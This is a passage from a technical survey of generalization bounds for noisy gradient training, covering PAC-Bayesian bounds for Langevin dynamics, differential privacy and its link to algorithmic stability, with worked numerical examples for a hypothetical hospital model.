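Another approach compares the trained model with its random starting point instead of with a model trained on a neighbouring sample. PAC-Bayesian bounds limit the gap, averaged over the noise, using the divergence between the distribution of the trained weights and a distribution chosen before seeing the data. Mou and colleagues used such a bound to show that the contribution of early steps fades with weight decay. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025) adapts their proof to losses that are not Lipschitz.

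Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*, found a much simpler argument. They study continuous-time Langevin dynamics that starts from a Gaussian distribution ν, with weight decay matched to the variance of ν. Over time the weights approach the Gibbs distribution, whose density is proportional to ν(w)·exp(−R_S(w)/τ). Let P_t be their distribution at time t. By a version of the second law of thermodynamics, the divergence of P_t from the Gibbs distribution never increases. Writing out this statement for times 0 and t, the unknown normalising constant cancels, and

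KL(P_t‖ν) ≤ (E_ν R_S − E_{P_t} R_S)/τ

Training can therefore move the distribution away from its start by at most the fall in training loss divided by the temperature. If L_0 is the average training loss at the start and the evaluated loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the gap averaged over the noise is at most

√((L_0/τ + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

This bound doesn't depend on T, d, G or β. With 10,000 examples, L_0 = 0.69 and δ = 1%, it is 0.19 at τ = 0.001 and 0.59 at τ = 0.0001. It also answers the objection from random labels. At a temperature where the bound is small, a network can't memorise random labels, because the injected noise keeps its training error high. In experiments on small two-class image problems, Harel and colleagues found temperatures at which the training error plus the bound stayed below 0.5, the error of random guessing.

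The bound is small only if the temperature τ is well above 1/n, and a network may not be able to learn with that much noise. In linear regression with d much smaller than n, Harel and colleagues find that any τ well above 1/n and well below 1/d leaves the training and population losses almost unchanged. This is harder to show for deep networks. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, October 2026) proves that the expected training loss of a wide network with smooth activations falls exponentially fast to a floor. The floor is at least of order nτ, so the theorem guarantees a small training loss only when τ is well below 1/n. Since the generalization bound needs τ well above 1/n, the two results together don't guarantee a small loss on new data. *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation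 Regime* (2025) covers temperatures below 1/n, but its bounds for SGLD rely on convergence results that can require extremely long training.

### Differential privacy

Formally, an algorithm is differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring samples and every set E of possible outputs,

P(A(S) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε·P(A(S′) ∈ E) + q

for small ε and q. (The usual symbol for q is δ.) Subtracting P(A(S′) ∈ E) from both sides shows that the two probabilities differ by at most e^ε − 1 + q, and therefore

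γ ≤ M(e^ε − 1 + q)

*Learning with Differential Privacy* (2015) proves this for q = 0, and *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) proves it for any q. Applying the definition to the complement of E as well improves the bound to M(e^ε − 1 + 2q)/(e^ε + 1), which is about Mε/2 when ε is small and q is negligible. *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that privacy with ε = 0 is the same as a total variation distance of at most q. The divergence argument for noisy descent therefore also proves privacy with ε = 0.

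A stable algorithm need not be private. An algorithm that averages n numbers between 0 and 1 has γ = 2/n, but anyone who knows the average and n − 1 of the numbers can compute the last one. *Algorithmic stability via ensembling* (2026) gives examples in which the stability of an ensemble improves with n while the bound implied by total variation privacy does not.

The standard way to train privately is to clip each example's gradient and add noise to every step. By the usual accounting, as Boudou and colleagues state it, T full-batch steps give

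ε = 2ηG·√(2T·ln(1/q))/(nσ)

This grows as √T, like the stability bound. For the hospital's network after 100 steps, with σ = 0.01 and q = one in a million, ε is 0.105. The general conversion then gives γ ≤ 0.11, compared with 0.01 from the direct argument.

This accounting assumes that an observer sees the weights after every step. If the hospital releases only the final weights, later noise helps to hide the effect of earlier steps. Chien and Li (2024), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, build on earlier work for convex losses. They let the two runs drift apart until k steps before the end, when the runs are at most D apart because the weights stay in a set of diameter D. They then split the noise in each remaining step into two parts, one to hide the replaced example's effect on that step and one to hide 1/k of the distance D. Because the divergence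 depends on squared distances, hiding D in k equal pieces contributes only a term proportional to D²/k.

Their measure of privacy loss includes the KL divergence as a limiting case. For a convex smooth loss with η ≤ 2/β, choosing the best k and applying Pinsker's inequality gives, up to rounding,

γ ≤ M·√(DG/(nτ))

for any number of steps. This takes over from the √T bound once ηT exceeds 2Dn/G, and like the bound of Harel and colleagues it requires τ to be well above 1/n. For non-convex losses the privacy loss still levels off, but their formula has a plateau that doesn't shrink as n grows, since each step can stretch the distance that the noise has yet to hide.

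*Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (Watkins and Arora, 2026) cites a 2014 lower bound showing that private training of d weights on n records, with convex losses in a bounded set, must in the worst case leave an excess training loss of order √d/(nε). The paper's method adds noise only once, as a random linear term in the objective, and then runs ordinary gradient descent. In its example, a logistic regression with a million records, 10,000 weights and μ = 0.01 reaches ε = 1 with q = 10⁻⁷ after 1,500 steps, and the noise raises the expected training loss by at most 0.00005.

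At ε = 1, even the sharper conversion gives only γ ≤ 0.46. But the noise is the same for both samples, so it cancels when we compare the two runs. The contraction argument for strongly convex losses then gives γ ≤ 2G²/(μn) = 0.0002 for every draw of the noise. McDiarmid's inequality therefore applies to the model the hospital releases, without averaging over the noise.

When noise is added at every step, privacy can provide a guarantee for a single run. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2026) shows that if ε is at most 1/2 and q is far below ε/n², the gap exceeds a constant times Mε with probability of order e^(−ε²n), plus a small term that depends on q. The probability is over both the sample and the noise. Feldman and Vondrák point out that a weaker condition, privacy of individual predictions, is enough to bound the average over the algorithm's randomness. The averaged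 loss still has γ ≤ M(e^ε − 1), so their concentration theorem applies.

Adding more noise can make training less stable. Boudou and colleagues study training spread over many participants, some of whom may send arbitrary updates, while a server combines the updates using a rule designed to resist outliers. The noise that honest participants add to protect their data also makes malicious updates harder to spot. For small amounts of noise, the paper proves upper and lower bounds on γ that both increase with the noise. Beyond a threshold, the attackers can no longer tell whether a particular example was in the training data, and further noise makes training more stable.
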